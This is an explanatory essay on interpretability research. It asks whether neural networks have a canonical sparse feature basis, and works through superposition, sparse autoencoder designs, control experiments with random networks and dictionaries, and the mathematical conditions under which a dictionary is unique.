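# What evidence would show that a neural network has a canonical sparse feature basis

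## What a canonical sparse feature basis would be

A neural network represents its input as long lists of numbers called activation vectors. In a language model, each layer produces one vector for every token (a word or a piece of a word). A canonical sparse feature basis would be a definite, fixed set of directions that combine to form these vectors. Each direction would correspond to one property of the input, and only a few would be active at a time. Whether trained networks have such a basis is an open question in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to break networks into parts a person can understand.

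Neurons are mostly poor candidates for the pieces, although they are the obvious ones, since in many layers each number in the activation vector is the output of one neuron. For example, one neuron in the small language model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and it is hard to explain anything in terms of it.

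### Features as directions

The alternative is to look at combinations of neurons. A list of 512 activations is also a vector in a 512-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions across the neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if every feature has its own direction and the activation vector is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which adding an image network's vector for an elephant to its vector for a pink ball comes close to the vector for a picture containing both. Only the step from features to vector has to be linear, so the network can use any amount of nonlinear computation to detect the elephant from the pixels.

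There is no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three (any function of the input, any property a human would recognise, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron) and tentatively use the third. Their intuition is that, for example, cat and car seem like two features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem like mixtures. Both pairs carry the same information, because the originals can be recovered from the sum and difference, so preferring the first pair requires a criterion other than accuracy. The usual criterion is sparsity. If most pictures contain a cat or a car but not both, the first pair describes a typical picture with one nonzero number, while the second needs two.

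### Superposition

A space of *d* dimensions can hold at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably keeps track of far more properties than that. But if the directions only have to be nearly perpendicular, the number that fit grows exponentially with *d*, a result Elhage and colleagues take from high-dimensional geometry. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. It causes interference, meaning that one active feature makes others look weakly active.

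*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates a small case with three colours in a layer with two dimensions. The directions for red, green and blue can be placed 120 degrees apart, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the arithmetic of this arrangement. If only red is present, with strength 1, measuring the vector along the three directions gives 1 for red and −0.5 for each of the others. Replacing negative numbers with zero (an operation called ReLU) then recovers the correct strengths exactly. But if all three colours are present at equal strength, they cancel and the vector is zero. This is the same vector as for no colour, so no decoding scheme can tell the two cases apart.

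A network can store more features than it has dimensions as long as the features are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks with five features and two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

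### Why "basis" is a loose word

A basis of a *d*-dimensional space has exactly *d* directions, and every vector has exactly one set of coefficients in it. If a set has more than *d* directions, the coefficients are no longer unique, so it is not strictly a basis. Bricken and colleagues call such a set an "overcomplete" basis, and the usage has stuck, but "dictionary" is the safer word because it doesn't imply unique coefficients.

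Take a dictionary of five directions in four dimensions. Four of them are the axes, from d₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0) to d₄ = (0, 0, 0, 1), and the fifth is d₅ = (½, ½, ½, ½). All five have length 1. Suppose the activation vector is x = (1, 4, 1, 1). Two dictionary entries are enough to rebuild it:

x = 3d₂ + 2d₅ = (0, 3, 0, 0) + (1, 1, 1, 1)

The list of coefficients (0, 3, 0, 0, 2) is the code for x. But (1, 4, 1, 1, 0) also rebuilds x exactly, as does (1 − s, 4 − s, 1 − s, 1 − s, 2s) for any number s, so x has infinitely many exact codes. Only the original code, at s = 1, has as few as two nonzero entries. Choosing the sparsest code therefore restores the uniqueness that the extra direction removed.

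Here the dictionary was given, but for a trained network researchers have to learn it together with the codes from a large sample of activation vectors. This problem is called sparse dictionary learning, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) proposed recovering a network's features by solving it. Finding the sparsest code exactly is computationally intractable in general, even with a known dictionary. Bricken and colleagues also worried that stronger algorithms might recover features that the network itself cannot access. For both reasons, they favoured an approximation that needs little compute.

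### Sparse autoencoders

That approximation is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on activation vectors from the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a code z, and its decoder turns the code into a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices of learned weights, and b and c are learned offsets. The columns of D are the dictionary. Each column, together with the matching row of E, is one latent. The experimenter chooses the number of latents, called the dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues used dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. A latent is something the SAE has learned, while a feature is something the network has, and showing that the two correspond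 requires evidence.

In the original design, the ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries, multiplied by λ, a number the experimenter sets. In the example, this sum is 5 for the two-entry code and 7 for the four-entry code, so the two-entry code has the lower loss although both rebuild x perfectly. The sum stands in for the number of nonzero entries, which gradient descent can't minimize directly because its gradient is zero wherever it is defined.

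The L1 penalty also makes an SAE's activations too weak. Lowering the 3 in the code to 2.9 raises the squared error by only 0.01 but reduces the penalty by 0.1λ. For any positive λ, some small reduction lowers the total loss.

Gao and colleagues avoid this with a TopK SAE, which has no penalty at all:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latent values and sets the rest to zero, and its loss is just the reconstruction error. The experimenter therefore chooses the sparsity level k directly. With an L1 SAE, the experimenter has to tune the penalty weight λ and then measure how many latents are active on an average input.

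Suppose we apply a TopK encoder to the example, with k = 2, an offset of zero, and E equal to the transpose of D, which is how Gao and colleagues start training. The encoder takes the dot product of x with each of the five directions and gets 1, 4, 1, 1 and 3.5. It keeps the second and fifth entries, which are the right ones, but gives them values of 4 and 3.5 instead of 3 and 2. These errors are again due to interference, because d₂ and d₅ overlap and each dot product includes part of the other entry. E need not remain the transpose of D during training, and letting them differ can reduce such errors.

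Shi and colleagues describe many later designs. BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents across a whole batch of inputs, so k becomes an average and a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets any activation below it to zero. A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries, and training requires each of the smaller ones to reconstruct the activations on its own.

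### What "canonical" demands

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) defines a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. This means that there is only one such set, it leaves nothing out, and none of its units can be broken down into simpler ones.

Atomicity can conflict with sparsity. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and one for each shape, describes a blue square with two active entries. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, describes it with one. Both cover every coloured shape, but the second is sparser even though only the first is atomic. Selecting for sparsity alone, which was supposed to identify the right dictionary, would therefore pick the wrong one here.

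The same example shows that a claim of uniqueness has to say what it holds fixed. The first dictionary is smaller and the second gives shorter descriptions, so neither wins on both counts. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make these two quantities explicit. In their formal version, the activation vector for every input x satisfies

f(x) = Az(x)

where A has M columns of length 1, and the code z(x) has at most K nonzero entries, none of them negative. M is the dictionary size and K is what they call the description length. They also require that the columns of A not overlap too badly, so that the vector determines its sparse code. This is a demanding hypothesis. It asks for exact equality on every input, where an SAE only ever gets an approximation, and it assumes that each feature is a single direction and not, say, a curve.

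Even under ideal conditions, uniqueness cannot be literal. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give the reason in one line of algebra. Let P be a matrix that shuffles the order of a list and S one that multiplies each entry by some nonzero number. In the notation used for the SAE,

Dz = (DS⁻¹Pᵀ)(PSz)

The right-hand side uses a different dictionary and a different code to produce the same vector. In the running example, 3 times d₂ equals 1.5 times a vector twice as long, and the index 2 is an arbitrary label. No amount of data can determine the order or scale of the dictionary's directions, and nothing of interest depends on them, so two dictionaries that differ only in order and scale count as the same.

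SAE designers usually fix every dictionary direction at length 1, which removes the freedom of scale. Otherwise, as Leask and colleagues note, training could push the L1 penalty towards zero by making the directions longer and the activations smaller, without changing the reconstruction. Once the lengths are fixed and activations cannot be negative, only the order of the directions remains arbitrary.

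Without the sparsity assumption, any invertible matrix could replace PS in the equation, and "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" would be as good a pair of features as cat and car. A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the sparsity assumption together rule out every alternative except reorderings and rescalings of it.

### The hope for a complete list

Much of the interest in a full list of a network's features comes from AI safety. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive, and saw listing all its features as a promising way to get there. An auditor with a full list could say that a network contains no mechanism of a certain kind, rather than only that nobody has found one.

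This kind of audit depends on every part of the definition. If the list is incomplete, the absence of an entry for deception proves little. If some entries are compounds, one of them may include what the auditor is looking for under another name. If two different lists are equally good, two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same network without either making a mistake. Many less ambitious uses, such as monitoring one known feature or steering a model's behaviour with it, don't require a list that is complete, indivisible or unique.

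Early SAE researchers were optimistic that the list was within reach. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a study from an AI startup, proposed judging dictionaries by comparing them with one another, on the grounds that there are many ways for a dictionary to be wrong and "only one way to be right". In 2023, Bricken and colleagues made this hope an explicit hypothesis. They had seen broad latents split into several narrower ones as the dictionary grew (feature splitting), and they proposed that "there is some idealized set of features", the "true features", that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary could be arbitrarily large. On this view, a smaller dictionary gives a coarser summary of the same features, so choosing exactly the right size matters less than one might fear.

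An unlimited dictionary is not enough to define a canonical basis, though. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly by having a latent for every possible direction, but it would reveal no structure. The conjecture therefore needs a further condition, at least on the sparsity level, to be well defined. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether the "true features", if found, would be what a model is in some fundamental sense composed of or just a convenient description after the fact.

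## The rival hypotheses and the controls each test needs

The search for a canonical basis rests on two easily confused claims: that the network has such a basis, and that a given SAE finds it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that the hope of listing all of a model's features presupposes both. Researchers can only look for features through some tool, so nearly every experiment tests the two claims at once. A bad result may come from a flaw in the tool, and a good result may be unrelated to the network's features.

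### Missing features that exist

Researchers can test how an SAE fails to find features that exist by training it on artificial data built from a known dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made 100-dimensional vectors by adding together about 20 directions at a time from a list of 3,200 random ones. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity level. When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance in the data but found almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine above 0.8 (the cosine of two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular). A TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of the features from the same kind of data, which shows that they were recoverable.

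In a second version, some features were far more common than others, as in real text. The TopK SAE then recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three designs 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common. Explained variance was about 0.71 throughout.

Paulo and Belrose attribute such failures to the loss function, which is nonconvex. Training can stop at many different dictionaries that no small adjustment improves. The seed, a number that sets the random starting weights, helps determine where it stops. A network could therefore have exactly one best dictionary even if every training run produced a different one.

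The encoder can also cause errors. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility, which means that a linear readout can recover each feature. Linear representation does not guarantee linear accessibility, but the usual SAE design assumes both. In the earlier five-direction example, interference distorted the values of the correct latents.

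Even disagreement between runs is ambiguous. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 160 latents on synthetic data with 80 features. After matching, the latents' cosine similarity with the true features averaged 0.95, but the similarity between two separately trained dictionaries averaged only 0.77. With twice as many latents as features, several latents can match the same feature well, and each run ends up with a different selection.

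### Agreement without features

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method that gives nearly the same answer every time. It finds the direction along which the activation vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, a table of how the activations vary together. If no two directions have equal variance, they are unique apart from sign. The answer doesn't depend on a random starting point, and a large new sample from the same source barely changes the leading directions when their variances are well separated.

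Few researchers take these components for the network's features. PCA returns at most *d* directions in a *d*-dimensional space and forces them to be perpendicular, so it could not find features in superposition even if the network had them. It can also return mixtures, and do so reliably. Suppose a network represents cats and cars by directions a and b, each of length 1, with a cosine of 0.6 between them. Each is present in 10 percent of pictures, independently of the other and always with strength 1. The variance of each strength is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the covariance matrix is

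C = 0.09(aaᵀ + bbᵀ)

and multiplying it by the sum and the difference of the two directions gives

C(a + b) = 0.144(a + b)

C(a − b) = 0.036(a − b)

The principal components are therefore "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", the pair that sparsity was supposed to rule out. Since one has four times the variance of the other, PCA will return them in the same order for every large sample.

PCA gives consistent results because of its own rules, and any method with strong enough built-in biases will do the same, whether or not those biases suit the network. This effect can also matter when comparing SAEs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agree better across seeds than TopK SAEs but reconstruct activations less well.

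### The rival hypotheses

A canonical sparse basis requires fixed atomic directions. The best argument for them is that the idea led to a prediction that could have failed. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks gave reasons to expect sparse features in superposition. This implied that something like an SAE should find meaningful directions in real language models, and it did. Even Lewis Smith (2024), a prominent critic, calls this "genuinely quite great science" in the discussion of *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Changing some of the directions, such as one involved in refusing requests, also affects behaviour. Defenders can attribute much of the disagreement between SAEs to poor training, and Song and colleagues report considerably better agreement from well-tuned TopK SAEs.

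Another possibility is that the network has definite units, but some of them span more than one dimension. For example, a network might store the time of day as a point on a circle. The plane containing the circle may be definite even though no particular pair of axes in it is special. An SAE can represent only directions, so it must cover the circle with several latents, and different runs may place them differently. There could still be one correct list of units, but it would include planes and curves as well as directions. Language models do contain some multi-dimensional features, and Paulo and Belrose suggest that different ways of "linearizing" them could make SAEs with different seeds diverge.

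The more radical alternative is that many decompositions are equally good and none is canonical. Smith distinguishes two forms of the usual hypothesis. The weak form, that networks represent some things as directions, has considerable evidence behind it. The strong form is that a network's computation consists entirely of manipulating such directions. Finding more things that networks represent as directions does little to establish the strong form.

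Smith doubts that the world divides into simple concepts that directions could represent. For example, it is unclear whether "dog" is one concept or a compound of the breeds, and whether a network with a direction for dogs needs another for greyhounds. A larger dictionary can always draw finer distinctions, as with the coloured shapes, and there may be no dictionary size that gives the true list of concepts.

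Smith's other main argument, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something without explicitly representing it. A chess program might represent the board internally, but it still has to use that representation to choose a move. If it chose by an explicit rule, something else would have to apply the rule, so at some point there must be machinery that behaves the right way without following another explicit rule. A collection of circuits could therefore give a network its knowledge of how knights move, even if no direction in the network represents that rule.

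These arguments do not all count equally against a canonical basis. If concepts have no natural smallest size, that casts doubt on atomicity and uniqueness. The chess argument casts doubt on a different kind of completeness, because a dictionary could account for every activation vector in a layer and still omit much of the knowledge stored in the network's weights. Smith also objects to the assumption that every direction has a meaning people can understand in isolation. For example, a network might use one direction as a loop counter, which would make little sense to someone looking only at the texts that activate it. That direction could still be an atomic feature, and Smith agrees that interpretability is a separate assumption.

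Smith also argues that if the strong form were true, a wide enough or well enough tuned SAE should converge on the true features, but Smith knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. Later synthetic experiments partly answer this objection, because TopK SAEs can recover known features almost perfectly under favourable conditions. Smith has nevertheless become more confident, and wrote in a later review that the title should have said the hypothesis "is wrong".

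Paulo and Belrose reach a similar view from experiments. In one SAE trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of latents reappeared with a new seed, and they conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space rather than the features the model truly uses. They think of feature discovery as dividing the space into useful categories, which can be divided further. This is a reasonable way to treat the output of one SAE, but it is weaker as an argument that no true list of features exists. They explain the disagreement between seeds by a loss function with many local optima, which would produce the same disagreement even if a true list existed. Song and colleagues reply that even a pragmatic decomposition is more useful to science if its parts are stable.

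The remaining hypothesis is that the structure is real but does not come from anything the network learned. Text is already sparse, in the sense that any given word or topic is absent most of the time. If an input vector is x = Dz, with a sparse code z, then multiplying it by a matrix of random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

Suppose a layer's input is x = Ds, where D is a dictionary and s is a sparse code. Applying a linear map W gives Wx = (WD)s, which has the same code and a new dictionary, WD. If W is invertible, WD is unique whenever D is, and only then. An untrained layer could therefore have a unique sparse dictionary that comes entirely from its input. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) could also produce the structure, for example by selecting usefully from a large collection of arbitrary directions.

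The hypotheses lead to different expectations, although the table assumes a tool good enough to show the difference.

| Source of the structure | New seeds | Larger dictionaries | New data | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed atomic directions | The same directions return | New latents add missing features until the list is complete | The same directions return if the data contain those features | Changing one direction changes one property, in every context |
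| Multi-dimensional or curved units | The same subspaces return, with different directions inside them | Latents cover each subspace more and more finely | The same subspaces return | Moving within the whole subspace works better than pushing along one direction |
| Many equally good decompositions | Directions differ, but reconstruction is equally good | Latents keep splitting and regrouping | Directions follow the distinctions that matter in the new data | Several incompatible dictionaries work equally well |
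| The data | The same directions may return, even in an untrained network | Latents appear for rarer words and patterns | Directions change with the data | Effects reflect which words are present, not what the network has computed |
| The SAE | Directions depend on the starting weights or the SAE's built-in preferences | Scores improve even with random directions | Directions depend little on the data | Learned directions work no better than random ones |

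No single column is enough to decide between the hypotheses. Fixed directions would produce agreement between seeds, but so could the data or a method as rigid as PCA. A stable subspace with unstable directions inside it also doesn't prove that the subspace is the true unit. Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data in which 20 of the 100 features shared a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the shared region fairly consistently but not the 20 individual directions, even though those directions were real by construction.

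### Randomly initialised networks

If a measurement gives the same result on a network that has learned nothing, it can't be evidence of learned features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this control to Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random ones. For the first, they replaced every weight with random numbers of the same mean and variance. For the second, they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens). For the third, they used Pythia's published weights from before training. In a fourth comparison, they gave the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

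They trained TopK SAEs on all of these, with k = 32 and 64 times as many latents as dimensions, and sampled 100 latents from each. A large language model read texts that activated a latent and wrote an explanation of it. It then used the explanation to judge whether the latent was active on the tokens marked in a set of texts.

For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, and only the noise condition scored near chance. Random versions of the smallest models did relatively worse, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. Explained variance was also generally closer between the trained and random networks than between either and the noise condition.

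Latents from random networks seem to be easy to explain because they can stand for single words. A random network still gives each word a fairly consistent vector, so an SAE can learn a latent for it. For example, one latent from an untrained Pythia model responded to the word "trainers" in texts about tennis clubs, patient simulators and running shoes. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained networks but stayed low in random ones. Only the trained networks had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations.

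So high explanation scores don't establish whether an SAE has found anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues make this point and note that the result may be specific to language. Earlier work on chess found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A chess concept such as a fork doesn't have to be rare or correspond to any one symbol in the input, so a random network has less meaningful structure to pass on from its input.

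Agreement between seeds separates trained networks from random ones better than automatic explanation scores do. Gerasimov and colleagues trained many TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and called a latent stable if at least 95 percent of the other runs contained a latent whose cosine similarity to it was 0.7 or more. They repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The trained network had a large group of stable latents across a wide range of cosine thresholds, but the stable fraction collapsed in the random network, even though automatic explanations of the random network's latents could still score highly.

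This makes it unlikely that the text, the architecture and the TopK method alone produce the stability seen in trained GPT-2. It does not show that the stable latents are the network's features, because training could also create stable mixtures of features. The result also does not carry over to every other method. PCA is as repeatable on a random network as on a trained one, so its repeatability is not evidence about the effects of training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty need the same check, especially since they agree so well on trained networks.

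### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE instead. Their "frozen decoder" keeps its dictionary directions fixed at random values, and only the encoder and offsets learn. Their "frozen encoder" fixes the random directions that determine when latents respond, apart from their thresholds, and lets the decoder learn. In the "soft-frozen decoder", each dictionary direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

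They trained these on 500 million tokens, using layers from Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B. Besides explained variance, they measured how well the single most relevant latent predicts a concept such as sentiment or language, where guessing scores 0.5. They also tested causal editing, for example by transferring latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checking whether the model then placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as its language. The following scores are for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with an average of 160 active latents.

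| Version | Explained variance | Concept prediction | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automatic explanations scored 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Across all the layers, models and designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested, the trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on concept prediction in 21 and on causal editing in 20. Their claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is therefore too strong. In some settings, the editing test hardly distinguishes trained SAEs from frozen ones. On layer 19 of Gemma, for example, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.51 and all the frozen ones scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

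The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of around 0.02, so training can still align the decoder with features far more closely than chance would. The fully frozen versions are a cleaner control, and they do noticeably worse at reconstruction.

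A dictionary of fixed random directions scores within 0.03 of a trained one at predicting concepts. Among 73,728 latents, at least one is likely to correlate with almost any common concept, so a good score on this test is poor evidence that a particular direction belongs to the network. Korznikov and colleagues also found that 5 percent of the way through training, most of a JumpReLU SAE's directions had barely moved from their initial values, yet explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. An SAE can apparently achieve much of its reconstruction without changing its initial directions much.

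Comparing seeds would reveal a dictionary that stayed this close to its random start. If two latents from independent runs both moved as far towards the same feature as the soft-frozen rule permits, the cosine between them would be only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, far below the 0.7 that Gerasimov and colleagues require for a match. Latents that reappear across seeds in ordinary SAEs must therefore have moved much further.

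### Synthetic data with known features

Random baselines help catch tests that are too easy to pass. Synthetic data with known features can reveal tests that fail when they should succeed. Song and colleagues generated 50,000 vectors in 8 dimensions, each with exactly 3 active features out of 16 random directions. To measure how well SAEs recovered these features, they matched each latent with a different true feature and averaged the absolute cosines. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 and standard ReLU SAEs 0.63. Agreement between runs with different seeds rose along with recovery during training and ended at a similar level, which is some reason to use agreement as a stand-in for recovery when the true features are unknown.

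The lower score may mean that the standard SAE recovered almost nothing. Directions overlap a great deal in eight dimensions, and by a rough calculation 16 random ones would score about 0.6 after the same matching. The comparison may also have put the standard SAE at a disadvantage, because Song and colleagues drew the feature strengths from a bell curve centred on zero. About half were negative, and a ReLU latent can't represent both positive and negative amounts of the same feature.

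Success here shows that a TopK SAE can find a unique dictionary when one exists, its features are equally common, and the experimenter knows the number of features and the sparsity level. It can't show that a language model's activations were generated this way. Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where frozen TopK SAEs were again competitive with fully trained ones.

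A test also needs synthetic data with no features to find. Heap and colleagues compared sparse synthetic data with Gaussian noise of the same mean and standard deviation. At the same explained variance, SAEs could encode the sparse data much more sparsely than the noise. But after both datasets passed through a small random network, the difference nearly disappeared, because the network's output was fairly sparse even when its input was noise. A sparse code and a good reconstruction can therefore come from an untrained network whose input had no sparse features.

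## Checking the mathematical conditions for uniqueness

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) that reconstructs a layer well from sparse codes shows that at least one dictionary works. Training more SAEs may reveal others, but it cannot prove that no others exist. A uniqueness theorem can prove this if the network meets the theorem's conditions.

A canonical basis must meet two uniqueness conditions that are easy to confuse. Given only the activation vectors, there must be just one dictionary that provides sparse codes for all of them. Each vector must also have only one sparse code in that dictionary, because a list of features is of little use if the network's state on some input could equally well be two different combinations of them.

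In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained language-model SAEs that reconstruct the 768-dimensional activations at layer 12 of Pythia-160M from 4,096 latents, with 40 active at a time.

### When a vector has only one code

Suppose two different codes z and z′ rebuild the same vector, so that Dz = Dz′. Then D(z − z′) = 0, so the dictionary directions on which the codes differ are linearly dependent. If each code has at most k nonzero entries, the two differ in at most 2k entries. Two such codes can therefore exist only if some set of 2k or fewer directions is linearly dependent.

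The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set. If 2k is less than the spark, no vector has two different codes with at most k nonzero entries. Otherwise, at least one vector does. In the earlier example of five directions in four dimensions, any four directions are linearly independent, but the five together are dependent, so the spark is 5. Because 2 × 2 is less than 5, no other two-entry code could have rebuilt (1, 4, 1, 1).

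Any 769 directions in 768 dimensions are dependent, so the spark can be at most 769, which would allow k to be as high as 384. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, prove that almost every dictionary reaches this limit, meaning that randomly chosen directions do so with probability one. Confirming it for a particular trained dictionary is far harder. For k = 40, a direct check would have to cover about 6 × 10¹⁶⁹ sets of 80 directions. Computing the spark is NP-hard in general, so probably no fast method always works.

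Mutual coherence is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine, μ, between any two different directions in the dictionary. To see what it guarantees, take any p directions and write out the table of their dot products. The diagonal entries are 1 and the others are at most μ in size. If the other entries in a row cannot add up to 1, the directions must be independent. Applying this to sets of 2k directions shows that every code with k entries is unique if

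k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

In the five-direction example, the fifth direction has a cosine of ½ with each axis, so μ = ½ and the coherence guarantee covers only k = 1. Codes with two nonzero entries are also unique, but the coherence bound doesn't show this because it uses only the largest cosine between any two directions.

In a large dictionary, this pessimism is fatal. A standard result called the Welch bound limits how far apart *m* directions in *d* dimensions can be:

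μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

This is because the *m* × *m* table of dot products has rank at most *d* and its diagonal sums to *m*, so the squares of its entries must sum to at least m²/d. The diagonal contributes only *m* of this total. The other entries must supply the rest, and the largest of them in absolute value is at least their root mean square.

For 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, the Welch lower bound on coherence is √(3,328 / 3,144,960) = 0.0325. Coherence can therefore guarantee uniqueness only up to k = 15, even for a dictionary that meets the bound. A guarantee for k = 40 requires coherence below 1/79, or about 0.0127, which is possible for 4,096 directions only if the layer has at least 2,474 dimensions.

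Actual dictionaries are much further from qualifying. By a rough calculation, the closest pair among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.19, enough to guarantee uniqueness up to k = 3. Nelson and colleagues cite earlier findings that ordinary SAE dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions, because code entries cannot be negative. Such a pair puts μ close to 1 and reduces the guarantee to k = 1. Coherence therefore cannot settle whether the codes are ambiguous for an SAE of this size.

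Spark has a different weakness, which is that it takes no account of error. Two directions a thousandth of a degree apart are independent, but an SAE with any reconstruction error could not tell which of them was active. The restricted isometry property deals with this. A dictionary has the property at level δ if

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for every list of coefficients v with at most 2k nonzero entries. In other words, the dictionary roughly preserves the length of sparse lists. If two codes each rebuild x with an error of at most ε, then Dz and Dz′ are at most 2ε apart, and the left-hand inequality gives

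‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε / √(1 − δ)

If δ is below 1, exact codes are unique and small reconstruction errors allow only small differences between codes. For example, if δ were 0.5 and the activation vectors had length 1, an error of 0.01 would keep any two codes within 0.03 of each other. But the TopK SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia had a mean squared error of 0.166, or a typical error of 0.41. With an error that large, the bound allows the codes to differ by more than 1, so it hardly constrains them. Finding the exact δ is also intractable, because it involves the same 10¹⁶⁹ sets of directions as finding the spark.

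### When the data allow only one dictionary

If the dictionary is unknown, the evidence for it has to come from how features combine. For example, nine features can be arranged in a three-by-three grid, with three active at a time. Activation vectors that use the top row span a three-dimensional subspace, and those that use the left column span another. If the directions satisfy the spark condition, these two subspaces intersect only along the direction of the top-left feature. The six row and column subspaces are therefore enough to determine all nine directions, although there are 84 possible combinations of three features.

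Any rival dictionary must represent the same vectors. It has only a finite number of combinations of directions, so with enough vectors from one row, at least three independent ones must share a combination. Those three determine the whole subspace. The rival dictionary therefore contains the same six subspaces, which intersect in the same nine directions.

Hillar and Sommer use an argument of this kind to prove that suitable data have only one dictionary. The original dictionary must satisfy the spark condition, but the alternative can be any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs the data exactly with k-sparse codes, regardless of which algorithm found it.

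The theorem requires a lot of data. Its basic version uses kC² specially constructed codes, where C is the number of ways to choose k features from the dictionary. Song and colleagues adapted this version to explain why TopK SAEs agree with one another. Their toy experiment used 50,000 samples. It had 16 features with 3 active at a time, so C is 560 and the theorem requires 3 × 560² = 940,800 codes.

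The toy data do have a unique dictionary, but proving it requires a different version of the theorem. Hillar and Sommer also prove that k + 1 codes with random strengths are enough for each combination. The toy data therefore need 4 × 560 = 2,240 codes, and 50,000 random samples provide about 89 for each combination. For a real SAE, every version of the theorem requires an impractically large number of codes.

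| Theorem | 16 features, k = 3 | 4,096 features, k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer, constructed codes | 940,800 | 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ |
| Hillar and Sommer, random strengths | 2,240 | 1 × 10⁹⁸ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, noisy data | 17,936 | 5 × 10¹⁰¹ |

For comparison, Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million tokens.

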